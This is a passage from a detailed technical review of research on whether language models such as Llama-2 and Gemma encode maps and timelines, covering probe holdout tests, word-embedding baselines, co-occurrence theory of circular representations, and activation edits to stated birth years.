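The R² on these six places is 0.94, slightly above the best score for Llama-2-70B on places worldwide.

This probe has two weaknesses that a probe on a real map wouldn't have. It predicts the same latitude for Tromsø and Bergen, so it can't order places within a country. It also can't locate places in a new country. If it were trained without Norwegian places, it would have no weight for Norway and would put Tromsø at the average latitude of its Kenyan and Chilean places, about 17° south.

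Gurnee and Tegmark expected Llama-2 to have nearly independent features for country membership. To test whether their probes relied only on these features, they used block holdouts, which leave a whole country or period out of the probes' training data.

### Leaving out a country or a century

Gurnee and Tegmark left out one block at a time, fitted a new probe on the rest and tested it on the missing block. The table gives the average proximity error for Llama-2-70B (lower is better).

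| Dataset | Block left out | Error with block in training | Error with block left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | Country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US places | State | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | Borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | Century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | Decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| News headlines | Year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

The error for world places more than doubles, to 0.164, but stays well below 0.5, the score for random guessing. A stricter baseline is a probe that has only unrelated country labels. It would put a missing country at the centre of its training data, which is a better guess than a random point. If places filled a disc evenly and all the other predictions were accurate, putting every missing place at the centre would give an error of about 0.29. The real error is clearly lower, so unrelated country labels can't explain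 the whole result. For New York, the error is 0.433, which is little evidence that the probe can place an unseen borough.

Plots of the predictions show that the probe tends to place countries left out of its training data in the right direction from the centre of that data, but in the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark suggest that the model has its own coordinates and that the probe memorises how to convert them into latitude and longitude. They call this weak evidence, because a hierarchy of labels could have the same effect. For example, if the model also had a feature for Scandinavia, a probe trained on Sweden and Denmark would give that feature a northern weight, which would move its predictions for Norway north too.

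Leaving a century out of the probe's training data makes almost no difference to the error for historical figures. The probe therefore can't be relying on a separate, unrelated label for each century, but it could still be relying on labels that overlap. Writers discuss people of the fifteenth century in some of the same terms as people of the fourteenth and sixteenth, so a probe trained without the fifteenth century could still learn those terms from the other two.

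A larger model hardly helped with unseen countries. The error was 0.170 in Llama-2-7B and 0.164 in Llama-2-70B, even though R² on ordinary test places rose from 0.881 to 0.911.

### What word associations already provide

Barenholtz asked how much of the probes' success requires a language model. The revised version of the study, from autumn 2026, uses the same places, historical figures and training-test split as Gurnee and Tegmark, but replaces each name's activation with the average of the static embeddings of its words.

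| Representation | R², coordinates | R², year of death |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Word2Vec | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| fastText | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.88 | 0.79 |

An earlier version of the study reported an R² of 0.71 to 0.87 for 100 selected cities. The lower scores here are for tens of thousands of places, many of them less well known.

Wikipedia2Vec's article vectors do better because each one belongs to a single known person or place. On coordinates, they match Pythia-2.8B and fall 0.11 short of Llama-2-7B. On year of death, they reach an R² of 0.80, compared with 0.82 for Llama-2-7B, a difference that could be due to chance, and their median error is 109 years, compared with Llama-2-7B's 84.

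Barenholtz also looked for the words whose GloVe vectors are most similar to those of place names in each direction. Names of eastern places are closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "centred", while names of western places are closer to the names of American universities, such as "ucla" and "purdue". Names of southern places are closer to "mozambican", "madagascar" and "dengue". A place name's similarity to a single word can correlate with the place's coordinate at up to 0.45, although the word doesn't state a location.

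Removing the directions spanned by country names lowered GloVe's R² for latitude by 0.095, about three times as much as removing the directions spanned by similar random words. Most of the score remained, so the latitude information doesn't depend only on country names.

These baselines show that associations between words, or between words and a known entity, are enough to produce a high R². They don't rule out a map-like arrangement of those associations. If static embeddings place neighbouring countries near each other, both they and the language model may contain a rough map. Barenholtz claims only that accurate decoding doesn't distinguish a representation of the world from associations in text.

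### How much of the score comes from the group?

Most of the variation in the world dataset lies between countries. Barenholtz measured this with an oracle, a predictor that is given each place's true country and predicts the average position of that country's training places. Its R² is 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than that of any probe on Llama-2. An oracle given only the century of death has an R² that rounds to 1.00.

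The second result follows mostly from arithmetic. Death years spread evenly over a century have a standard deviation of 29 years, compared with roughly 450 years for the whole dataset. Knowing the century therefore removes about 99.6% of the variance in any such set of dates. The result shows that R² is a poor test of fine detail, but it doesn't show how a model stores dates.

Within-group correlation, a more sensitive test, subtracts each country's average from both the true and predicted values, then correlates what remains. A probe that only sorted places into countries would score about 0, and a perfect map would score 1. Llama-2-7B scored 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, and its correlation within centuries was only 0.12. Barenholtz concludes that language models outperform static embeddings mostly by putting items into the right country or century.

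But low scores could also come from a genuine map with large errors. If the errors are random and unrelated to the groups, the expected within-group correlation is approximately

r = √(R²w / (R²w + 1 − R²))

where w is the share of the variance that lies within groups. This is about 0.04 for latitude, 0.03 for longitude and 0.004 for year of death. The table compares the correlations that Barenholtz measured with the ones this formula gives for a blurred map or timeline of the same overall accuracy.

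| Representation | Latitude: measured / blurred map | Longitude: measured / blurred map | Death year: measured / blurred timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.06 / 0.19 | 0.05 / 0.18 | 0.05 / 0.06 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.20 / 0.34 | 0.12 / 0.32 | 0.10 / 0.10 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.35 / 0.48 | 0.23 / 0.42 | 0.12 / 0.12 |

For dates, the measured correlations are almost exactly what a smooth but blurred timeline would produce. A probe that is often wrong by a century can't reliably tell whether someone who died in 1420 died before someone who died in 1460, however the model arranges the years. The weak ordering within centuries is therefore not evidence that the model represents only century labels.

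For places, every measured correlation is lower than a uniformly blurred map would produce, so the probes' predictions depend more on country than such a map would explain. The relative shortfall is largest for GloVe and smallest for Llama-2-7B.

Barenholtz also replaced each of Llama-2-7B's predictions with the average prediction for the place's true country. This discards all differences within countries, yet R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude. Averaging by century in the same way raised R² for year of death from 0.78 to 0.94. Averaging would also improve a noisy map, because it cancels random errors and loses only the variance within groups, which is small.

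### Leaving out a whole continent

When one country is left out of the training data, the probe can still learn from neighbouring countries. Barenholtz prevented this by leaving out whole continents. The table gives the median errors in degrees of latitude and longitude.

| Continent left out | GloVe | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 24.7 / 32.9 | 19.5 / 16.9 |
| Americas | 19.1 / 141.9 | 26.6 / 152.5 |
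| Asia | 12.0 / 76.9 | 6.5 / 70.3 |
| Europe | 37.8 / 38.7 | 34.4 / 23.6 |
| Oceania | 61.2 / 168.2 | 54.4 / 147.8 |
| None (random test places) | 12 / 34 | 3 / 8 |

Llama-2-7B's typical error in latitude was about the distance from Paris to Dakar when Europe was left out, and its typical error in longitude was about the gap between New York and Delhi when the Americas were left out. Across all five continents, R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. Every representation scored below zero on both coordinates, including the entity vectors (−0.03 and −0.68).

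The representation could contain information even though R² is negative here. R² compares the probe's errors with those from guessing the mean of all the test places, but the probe never sees the missing continent, so the mean of its training data is farther from that continent. Based on rough average positions for the five continents, always guessing the training mean would give an R² of about −0.4 for latitude and −0.7 for longitude. The Llama-2-7B probe does slightly better than this on latitude and about the same on longitude.

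Longitude is also an unfair target in this test. The Americas lie west of Europe and east of Oceania, but the probe has to put them at one end of a straight line. If the model represents longitude as a circle, a probe trained without the Americas might extend the line in the wrong direction. Predicting points on a globe, as Konkol and colleagues did for word embeddings, would avoid this problem. But longitude's wraparound wouldn't explain the failure on latitude, which doesn't wrap around. Places in North America and Asia cover most of Europe's latitudes, yet a probe trained on them misplaces Europe by 34°.

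The failure could still be due to the probe rather than the model. A probe with thousands of weights and only four continents to fit can find many directions that separate those four correctly, and most of them may have nothing to do with latitude elsewhere. The result shows that ordinary training finds a direction that doesn't extend to a new continent, but another direction might.

The probes did better on dates. Barenholtz divided the historical figures into five periods of equal size and left out each in turn. R² was 0.19 for Llama-2-7B and 0.11 for Pythia, but −0.11 for GloVe, −0.16 for Word2Vec and −0.27 for the entity vectors. For people who died between 1600 and 1814, the median error was 97 years for Llama-2-7B and 183 for GloVe. Guessing the average date of the other periods would miss by roughly 300 years, so the probes on both Llama-2-7B and GloVe placed the missing period about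 right.

Errors were much larger for the earliest and latest periods (509 and 337 years for Llama-2-7B) because the probe had to extrapolate beyond the dates in its training data. Even so, this is the only holdout in which both language models clearly generalised better than static vectors. The entity vectors matched Llama-2-7B's R² on ordinary test figures but did much worse on held-out periods.

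### Removing the country from the activations

The best evidence that place probes find more than labels such as country comes from another of Barenholtz's experiments. For each country, Barenholtz estimated the part of the activation that country membership alone predicts, which is roughly the average activation of the country's places. Barenholtz then subtracted this part from each place's activation and trained a new probe on what remained. The new probe can't use a country label, because the subtraction removed it.

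The table gives within-group correlations for Llama-2-7B. For the last two rows, Barenholtz also removed either the part that static embeddings could predict or an equal amount of variance along random directions.

| Activations used | Latitude within countries | Longitude within countries | Death year within centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Group removed | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
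| Group and static embeddings removed | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.03 |
| Group and random directions removed | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.13 |

Removing the country made the new probe better at ordering places within countries. Pythia-2.8B improved even more, from 0.20 and 0.12 to 0.47 and 0.49. The original probe probably did worse because it minimises total squared error, and about 96% of the variance in latitude lies between countries. It therefore relies on the directions that best separate countries, which also vary within countries for reasons unrelated to location. Once the differences between countries are gone, a probe can reduce its error only by ordering places within each country.

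The new probe's overall R² was only 0.01, which Barenholtz reports as the loss of nearly all the original probe's performance. Even a perfect map would lose nearly all of it, because subtracting the country averages would leave at most the 4% of the variance in latitude that lies within countries. The within-country correlation of 0.55 explains about 30% of that 4%, which gives an overall R² of about 0.01. The drop in R² therefore doesn't distinguish a map from a set of labels, but the rise in within-country correlation shows that Llama-2-7B represents more than country labels.

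Much of this extra information isn't in the static embeddings. Removing everything the embeddings linearly predict beyond country membership lowered the correlations by only 0.07 for latitude and 0.12 for longitude, relative to the random control. Adding the static embeddings to the full activations raised R² by no more than 0.01, so the activations already contain nearly all the information in the embeddings that a linear probe can use.

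Finer labels could still explain the result. A model with features for Scotland, Texas and Siberia would order places within countries fairly well without having continuous coordinates. The test places came from a random split, so the probe had already been trained on other places in most of these regions. Large countries also strongly influence the correlation, since their places lie furthest from the national average, and people mention their states or provinces most.

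Some of the names contain such a label, so a probe that learns where Iowa is will order "Iowa's Dallas County" correctly within the United States. Repeating the experiment without these names, and leaving out whole states or provinces, would show how much of the 0.55 depends on regional labels. In the earlier holdouts of US states, the error for unseen states in Llama-2-70B was only 0.188, which makes it unlikely that unrelated state labels explain everything.

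For historical figures, the same procedure had almost no effect. It left the correlation within centuries at 0.13, and removing the static embeddings as well reduced it to 0.03. Century accounted for less than 4% of the variance in the activations for people, while country accounted for a fifth to a quarter of the variance for places. Country is therefore a much larger part of how these models represent places than century is of how they represent people.

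### Labels with a geometry of their own

Labels and a map are distinct alternatives only if the labels are unrelated to each other. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, showed that yes/no features can form a shape. They trained a small network to compress and rebuild lists recording which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages of Wikipedia. The lists did not give any word's position in a sequence. The network's vectors for the twelve months nevertheless formed a ring in calendar order, because months close together in the year tend to appear in the same passages.

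Prieto and colleagues tested when this happens in a simpler experiment. They gave a network twelve artificial features whose correlations followed a cycle, and varied the number of dimensions available to store them. With fewer than six dimensions, the features formed a ring. With six to ten, they formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. With twelve, each feature had its own direction and the ring disappeared. Correlated features share directions when there are too few dimensions or when training penalises large weights.

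Country labels could behave the same way. If "in Norway" and "in Sweden" point in similar directions because the two countries appear in similar texts, a probe trained on Sweden will put Norway in roughly the right part of the world. The probe would fail on a continent whose countries resemble none of those it was trained on. This pattern matches the holdout results, although the experiments by Prieto and colleagues didn't involve a language model or any places.

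Two earlier findings also suggest that country labels are strongly represented and related to one another. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* found that, in models much smaller than Llama-2, cities in the same country always had more similar activations than cities in different countries. In embedding models, Feuerstein and colleagues needed only two pairs of places to put others roughly in order of latitude and longitude. Two pairs are too few to supply an average position for every country, but country labels arranged by similarity would be enough to explain the result.

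Gurnee and Tegmark propose a structure between labels and continuous coordinates, which they call a "discretized hierarchical mesh". The model would have reference points at several scales, such as continents, countries and cities. It would represent each place as a weighted combination of the nearest points, so it could represent positions that have no label. They expect larger models to have more points and finer scales.

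The mesh fits the evidence from places reasonably well, but many other structures with strong regional groups would too. Gurnee and Tegmark present the mesh as a conjecture and suggest examining models at different stages of training. If separate country features appeared first and only later moved into a geographic arrangement, that would be hard to explain with labels alone.

### Limits of the comparison

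Comparing the entity vectors with a language model is unfair because each vector is already matched to the correct person or place, while Llama-2 has to infer the identity from the name. The vectors also come from Wikipedia, the source of the place names. They exist for only 89% of the places and 63% of the historical figures, and these are easier cases for every method. For example, Llama-2-7B's R² on year of death is 0.82 for people who have an entity vector and 0.68 for those who don't. The simpler baseline, however, ignores word order because it averages the word vectors in a name, so it probably understates what associations between words can provide.

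The largest transformer that Barenholtz tested has 7 billion parameters. Larger models may order places better within countries or do better on missing continents, but their higher R² does not show that they do. Llama-2 improves only slightly on missing countries between its 7-billion and 70-billion versions, which gives no strong reason to expect either improvement.

Chu and colleagues show with newer models that performance on familiar regions is a poor guide to performance on new ones. They withheld some regions of Los Angeles and London during training. Models that received the coordinates as text were best at recalling descriptions of locations in the training data. Models that received a continuous encoding of location, designed to give nearby places similar encodings, did better in the withheld regions. These results are only an analogy for how a model represents places it is given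 by name, because these models received the location as input.

The comparison with static embeddings also leaves out causal evidence. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test that could provide some. It covers 3,552 cities and treats country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude as separate attributes. The researchers patch only the part of an activation that supposedly encodes one attribute. If they replace Paris's continent with Tokyo's, the model's output should now place Paris in Asia but still give French as the language spoken there. A method scores well if it changes the chosen attribute and leaves the others unchanged.

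*MIB* (2025), a later benchmark, applied this test to country, continent and language, and generally found that they could be located and separated. That supports the idea that models have distinct country and continent features, but it doesn't show whether latitude depends on them. The same method could test this by changing a city's country and checking whether the latitude the model states changes too. A failure to separate country from latitude would be ambiguous, because the method might have missed the right part of the activation.

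Barenholtz recommends testing places whose location differs from what their names and associated words would suggest. Cayenne, the capital of French Guiana, for example, is legally part of France and has French institutions, but it lies in South America at about 5° north. A probe that relied on associations with France would place it too close to Europe, while one that read an accurate map would place it north of Brazil. A useful test would need many such places and would have to exclude those whose unusual location is often discussed in the training text.

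## Why does training on text produce lines, circles and maps?

Texts that mention December often mention January, and texts that mention Norway often mention Sweden. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues argue that this tendency is enough to produce the shapes found in language models. If the distance in time or space between two things mainly determines how often their names appear together, the shape formed by the word vectors can be derived with linear algebra. They prove this for static word embeddings, then compare the predicted shapes with those in larger models.

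### From word counts to vectors

Methods such as Word2Vec learn only from *co-occurrence*, which is how often two words appear within a few words of each other. Let P_ij be the probability that a randomly chosen pair of nearby words consists of i and j, and let P_i be the overall probability of word i. Karkada and colleagues use a normalised measure:

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j)

M is 0 for words that appear together as often as chance predicts, 1 for words that do so three times as often, and −1 for words that do so a third as often. M lies between −2 and 2.

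Some of the same researchers had already shown that training Word2Vec is roughly the same as choosing vectors whose dot products match M as closely as possible. The best vectors come from the eigenvectors of M. An eigenvector is a list with one number per word that keeps its pattern when multiplied by M and changes only in scale. The scaling factor is its eigenvalue, λ. If v(i) is the number for word i, the word's coordinate along that component is

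√|λ| × v(i)

Patterns with large eigenvalues therefore become the leading principal components, and an embedding with few dimensions keeps only those.

### Why the components are waves

Suppose that M depends only on the distance between two months, so that it has the same value for January and February as for November and December. Karkada and colleagues call this *translation symmetry*, because shifting both months by the same amount leaves M unchanged. We can then write C(d) for the value of M when two months are d steps apart. In the twelve-by-twelve table of these values, each row is the row above it shifted by one place.

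Now multiply this table by a wave, cos θj, where j is the number of the month. The months d steps before and after month j both have the weight C(d), and their wave values add up to

cos θ(j + d) + cos θ(j − d) = 2 cos(θd) × cos(θj)

The factor 2 cos(θd) is the same for every month. Adding up all the distances therefore gives the original wave multiplied by a constant, so the wave is an eigenvector. It only has to fit a whole number of cycles, n, into the year. Its eigenvalue is

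λ_n = C(0) + 2[C(1) cos(30°n) + C(2) cos(60°n) + … + C(5) cos(150°n)] + C(6) cos(180°n)

For n from 1 to 5, cosine and sine waves of the same frequency have the same eigenvalue. Plotting a cosine against a sine of equal size gives a circle, so translation symmetry alone produces circles. How quickly C falls with distance determines which circle is largest.

Real text follows this pattern approximately. Karkada and colleagues counted co-occurrences in 2.7 billion words of English Wikipedia and found that C falls roughly exponentially for both months and years. In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) found that distance alone accounted for 87% of the variation between pairs of months in a Wikipedia sample of 17 million words.

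### The circle of months

To predict the size of each circle, Karkada and colleagues place the year on a scale from −1 to 1, so that six months is one unit. They use the kernel (the function that gives co-occurrence at each distance)

C(x) = Σ exp(−|x + 2m| / σ), summed over all whole numbers m

where σ sets how slowly co-occurrence falls. The sum is there because a text that mentions April and January could mean the January before, the one after, or one further away. With many evenly spaced points, the squared amplitude of the wave with n cycles per year is

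a_n² = 2σ / (1 + π²n²σ²)

The table gives the first three waves for σ = 1.

| Cycles per year | Squared amplitude | Radius compared with the first circle | Share of total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 1 | 59% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.52 | 16% |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 7% |

The first circle dominates, and a plot of the first two components shows the months in order around a ring. The second circle goes round twice a year, so January and July fall at the same point on it. Adding one of its waves as a third dimension makes the ring rise and fall twice, forming a saddle shaped like a Pringle crisp. Plots of language model activations for months show the same saddle.

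The circle dominates only if co-occurrence falls slowly. With σ = 0.1, the squared amplitudes would be 0.18, 0.14 and 0.11, so the ripples would be nearly as large as the circle.

Storan and colleagues compared the predictions with vectors computed from their Wikipedia sample. Neighbouring months were typically 31° apart on the first circle and 66° apart on the second, close to the predicted 30° and 60°. The average cosine similarity between predicted and actual positions across the first four components was 0.96, compared with 0.35 when they shuffled the months.

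The simplest version of the proof assumes that M has no negative eigenvalues, but in Wikipedia about half are negative. Karkada and colleagues show that a weaker assumption is enough for the waves to appear. They predict the frequencies and relative sizes of the waves well, but typically get the overall size of the shape wrong.

### Curves for years and sheets for states

Unlike the cycle of months, the range of years from 1700 to 2020 has two ends, so a wave across it doesn't have to complete a whole number of cycles. For an exponential kernel with σ = 1, the first component is proportional to sin(2.03x) and the second to cos(3.29x) minus its average, where x runs from −1 for the earliest year to 1 for the latest.

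The first component rises from early to late years and levels off near the ends. The second separates the middle years from both ends. Plotted against each other, the two form a horseshoe. Later components oscillate faster across the years, and plotting any two components against each other should give a Lissajous curve, the looping figure traced by two waves of different frequencies. Wikipedia embeddings for the years 1700 to 2020 form such curves, with kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia has so many articles about them that those years break the symmetry.

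Representing places requires waves in two directions. The strongest components should vary slowly across the map, for example from coast to coast, so that neighbouring places get similar values. Each place then has a position on a curved sheet. In simulations of a regular grid, Karkada and colleagues found that the sheet reproduced the middle of the grid accurately but distorted its edges.

The components for the 48 contiguous US states had to be computed numerically because the states are unevenly spaced. The calculation was based on the assumption that co-occurrence depends only on the distance between the centres of two states. The resulting maps vary slowly across the country and look similar to maps made from Wikipedia embeddings. This is weaker evidence than the results for months, because the maps were compared by eye and the assumed formula wasn't tested against real co-occurrence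 between states.

### Reading coordinates from a curve

As with numbers, a linear probe can recover a coordinate from these curved shapes as a weighted sum of waves. Karkada and colleagues prove a limit on the error of the best linear probe that uses the r leading components:

1 − R² ≤ (6/π²) / [(r/V)^(1/D) − √D/2]

D is the number of coordinates. V is 2 for a line (D = 1) and π for a map (D = 2). The formula applies when there are many evenly spaced points and slower waves always have larger eigenvalues. The table gives the lowest R² the formula allows.

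| Components | Line | Map |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| 21 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| 101 | 0.99 | 0.88 |

When the number of components, r, is large, the limit on the error falls as 1/r for a line but only as 1/√r for a map. Halving the limit therefore takes about twice as many components for a line and four times as many for a map.

Years are easier to decode than this limit suggests, because the proof assumes that the two ends of the line join up. The coordinate then has to jump from its highest value back to its lowest, and slow waves reproduce a jump badly. A line with separate ends has no jump, and for σ = 1 its first component alone gives an R² of about 0.95. That component mostly preserves the order of the years but compresses the spacing near the ends, which may help explain why Gurnee and Tegmark needed fewer components to recover order than scale.

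The limit applies to how well a probe can fit all the points, not to how well it predicts points it hasn't seen. Karkada and colleagues trained probes on 60 years chosen at random from 1900 to 2020 and tested them on the rest. The training error fell with the number of components at about the predicted rate, but the error on unseen years spiked when the number of components reached the number of training examples. Ridge regression removed the spike. The unseen years lay among the training years, so neither the proof nor this test shows how well a probe would predict a missing century or continent.

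### Removing the links between months

The months still formed a circle when Karkada and colleagues removed the information about how often months appear together. They set M to zero for every pair of months, as if months appeared together only by chance, and then computed new 1,000-dimensional vectors for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months were in the right order around the circle, and the similarities between their vectors closely matched the original co-occurrences.

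Other words supplied the missing information. "Ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", while "beach" appears more often with "August". December and January appear with many of the same words, so their vectors are similar.

Karkada and colleagues describe this with a model in which every seasonal word i has a peak time of year, t_i. Its probability of appearing at time t is

P(i | t) = P(i) × [1 + g(t − t_i)]

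where g is highest at zero and averages zero over the year. If words appear independently once the time of year is fixed, the co-occurrence of any two seasonal words depends only on the gap between their peaks. Translation symmetry then follows from the model and no longer has to be assumed.

The model also explains why the circle remains when the links between months are set to zero. This changes only 144 entries of M, while the eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words. When there are many seasonal words, the change hardly affects the leading components. An embedding with limited dimensions keeps those components and has little capacity left to reproduce the zeros.

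To test this explanation, Karkada and colleagues computed vectors from a small table containing only the months and a few other words, again with no links between months. Ten seasonal words, selected by how strongly their vectors followed the cycle of months, were enough to restore the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. Adding more seasonal words made the circle more accurate. The way the seasonal words were selected makes this result less surprising.

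The paper's abstract describes removing all sentences that contain two months, but the experiment changed the table, not the text. Deleting those sentences would be a harder test because it would also remove some of the links between months and seasonal words.

The same mechanism could explain how a model places towns that never appear in the same passage. The towns only need to appear near the same words typical of their region, such as the disease names and regional spellings that Barenholtz found.

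### Compression and tasks

Prieto and colleagues also trace the ring of months in their word-list network to co-occurrence, but explain it by a lack of space, which forces the words' vectors to overlap. Overlap usually causes errors, because one word makes another seem present in a passage when it isn't, but it helps when the two words often appear together. For example, "December" raises the network's estimate of the chance that "Christmas" is in the passage, which is often correct. Other words improved the reconstruction of "Christmas" in 81% of the test passages that contained it.

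The two theories make different predictions about what happens to the circle as an embedding gains dimensions. In Karkada and colleagues' theory, the circle remains, because training rewards vectors that match co-occurrence. Prieto and colleagues' network is rewarded for telling words apart, so the circle disappears once there are enough dimensions, as it did with their artificial features. In the network trained on Wikipedia, the months no longer formed a circle, but the Roman numerals from I to X still had an ordered structure. A language model also has to tell words apart, but it has many more words and concepts than dimensions, so training probably still favors representing them with shared directions.

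A map can also arise when places don't differ in how often they appear together. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to name the compass direction between pairs of cities chosen from the 1,000 largest in the United States. Each pair appeared only once, so the network couldn't use co-occurrence to learn which cities were close. A linear probe still recovered the coordinates of cities it hadn't been trained on, with an R² of 0.98.

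The network also relied on these coordinates. Its accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when the experimenters kept only the coordinate directions, and to 22% when they removed only those directions. It had learned coordinates because subtracting them gives the answer. A language model could learn some geography in the same way from sentences that state directions or distances, so finding a map in its activations doesn't establish that co-occurrence produced the map.

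### Distances along the curve

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, by Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, starts from two assumptions about the geometry of activations instead of from the text. The first is that each value of a concept, such as a year, has its own direction in the activations, and that this direction changes continuously with the value. The second is that, for nearby values, the cosine similarity between directions falls smoothly as the squared distance between the values grows. From these assumptions, Modell and colleagues prove that distances along the curve the directions trace are proportional to distances between the values.

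This theorem helps work out which scale a model uses, but it doesn't explain why training would satisfy the theorem's assumptions. Co-occurrence is one possible reason, but the two theories don't fit together exactly. With an exponential kernel, years twice as far apart in time are, at least over short gaps, only about 1.4 times as far apart in the embedding, so the curve is too jagged to have a definite length. An embedding that keeps only a limited number of waves smooths out the finest ripples, which makes Modell and colleagues' assumption reasonable again.

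The theories also explain the bends differently. Modell and colleagues suggest that the bends are useful because the extra dimensions let the next layer compute more complicated functions of a value with a single weighted sum. Karkada and colleagues argue that the bends follow from word statistics, whether or not the model uses them. Both explanations could be right, since training could preserve bends that are useful to later layers.

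Modell and colleagues found that in GPT-2's activations for the years 1900 to 1999, recent years were further apart than earlier ones. Distances along the curve had a correlation of 0.99 with the logarithm of the number of years before 2019, the year of GPT-2's release. This is a problem for simple translation symmetry, because if co-occurrence depended only on the gap between two years, neighbouring years would be equally far apart throughout the century. The theory could accommodate the result by measuring time on a logarithmic scale, but that would leave unexplained why text follows that scale.

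### Do the predictions hold in language models?

The proofs don't cover transformers, which are trained to predict the next token and change each word's vector according to its context. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) gives one reason to expect similar shapes in transformers anyway. It reports that a model's average attention between words correlates strongly with their co-occurrence. Words that often appear together would therefore also tend to exchange information inside the model.

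Karkada and colleagues checked their predictions in Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model with about two billion parameters. Its activations formed a ring for months, a curve for years and slowly varying patterns for US states. The state patterns also appeared in EmbeddingGemma, a smaller embedding model. Prieto and colleagues found a ring of months in a two-layer transformer, but they had trained it to list the words seen so far rather than predict the next one.

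The Gemma results also include patterns that distance alone can't explain:

- The model reads years one digit at a time, and years with the same final digits, such as 1735 and 1835, have similar activations.
- The strongest component for states separated names with two tokens, such as "New York", from the rest, so the researchers left it out of the comparison.
- "May" was out of place on the ring when it appeared alone, because it is also a verb. After the words "The month of the year is", it moved closer to its expected position in later layers.

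The last of these is an effect of context, which a theory of fixed word vectors can't describe. But the separate weekday clusters that Gupta and colleagues found are compatible with the theory, because it predicts where the seven words lie on a circle and doesn't require anything between them.

*Sky sphere representation in language models* (Berdnikov and Liokumovich, 2026), the most detailed test in large models, found that most of the open models tested, with around 100 billion parameters each, had a decodable map of the stars. The median error was as low as 12° to 21°, depending on the model.

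Storan and colleagues extended the co-occurrence theory to spheres and reanalysed these activations. If similarity depends only on the angle between two objects in the sky, the leading components should be spherical harmonics, the equivalent of waves on a sphere, with the slowest first, as for months. Five of the seven models showed this order. In Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters, similarity depended only partly on angle, which accounted for 49% of the variation, compared with almost none when the researchers shuffled the objects.

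The evidence that the sky map comes from co-occurrence is weaker. In the Wikipedia sample, the co-occurrence of sky objects was almost unrelated to the angles between them. Storan and colleagues found a relationship in four of 24 astronomy books, and used only those four to compute word vectors. The vectors formed a rough sphere, with an average cosine similarity of 0.55 to the true positions, compared with 0.22 by chance and 0.92 for Mistral.

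Their simulations suggest that 32 to 64 times as much text of this kind would be enough to match Mistral's accuracy. A large model could well have trained on that much, but it would also have trained on far more text in which the names of stars and constellations have nothing to do with the sky. Mistral may have used context to separate the two uses, as Gemma did with "May", or it may have learned part of the map from stated coordinates.

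## Do models use what they encode about place, date and size?

To find out whether a model uses a date or position it encodes, researchers change the encoded value and check whether the model's answer changes to match. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), a philosophy paper, separates two questions. The first is whether later processing responds to the internal structure at all. The colours of neurons in a brain, for example, might happen to mirror something in the world, even though no process in the brain responds to them. The second is whether the model's success at a task depends on how closely the structure matches the world.

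Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick took the vector that a model adds in certain layers when it turns "Poland" into "Warsaw", and added it to the model's activations on prompts about other countries. The model often named the right capital, such as Beijing for China, but the edit had no effect in 37% of cases.

Unlike a capital, which is a single fact, a quantity is a position on a scale. The strongest evidence that models use the quantities they encode comes from edits to people's birth and death years. There is much less evidence for coordinates.

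### Editing a year of birth

Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, edited representations of birth year, death year, population, elevation, latitude and longitude, mainly in Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B. For each property, they asked the model about 1,000 well-known people or places, with questions such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?", and saved the activation at the last token of the name. They used partial least squares to find the directions that vary most closely with the model's own answers, right or wrong.

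A few directions were enough to predict the stated values accurately, except for elevation. In Llama-2-13B, seven directions predicted the stated birth year with an R² of 0.91, while the R² for elevation was only 0.43.

To test whether these directions affect the answer, Heinzerling and Inui added a multiple of one direction u to the activation x:

x → x + αu

They varied α in 80 steps over the range seen in the training examples, and asked the question again for 100 new names per property. They made each edit in five neighbouring layers and on up to four tokens, because later parts of a network can partly undo a change made in one place. The table shows some of Llama-2-13B's answers for Popper, who was born in 1902. The edit weights are scaled so that the largest is 1.

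| Edit weight | Direction 1 | Direction 5 |
|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 1815 | 1880 |
| −0.6 | 1619 | 1882 |
| −0.1 | 1887 | 1882 |
| 0 | 1902 | 1902 |
| 0.3 | 1929 | 1929 |
| 0.6 | 1932 | 1968 |
| 1.0 | 1941 | 2012 |

Direction 1 predicts the model's answers best, but editing along direction 5 changes this answer more smoothly. The best direction for probing is not always the best for editing.

Across the 100 people, the rank correlation between the edit weight and the stated birth year was 0.84. It was 0.88 for elevation, 0.65 for population and 0.55 for longitude. Larger edits tended to give larger answers, but the answers could be implausible. For the German town of Zittau, the first step towards a larger population changed the answer from 40,000 to 10 million, and the largest steps gave 7.5 billion, roughly the population of the world.

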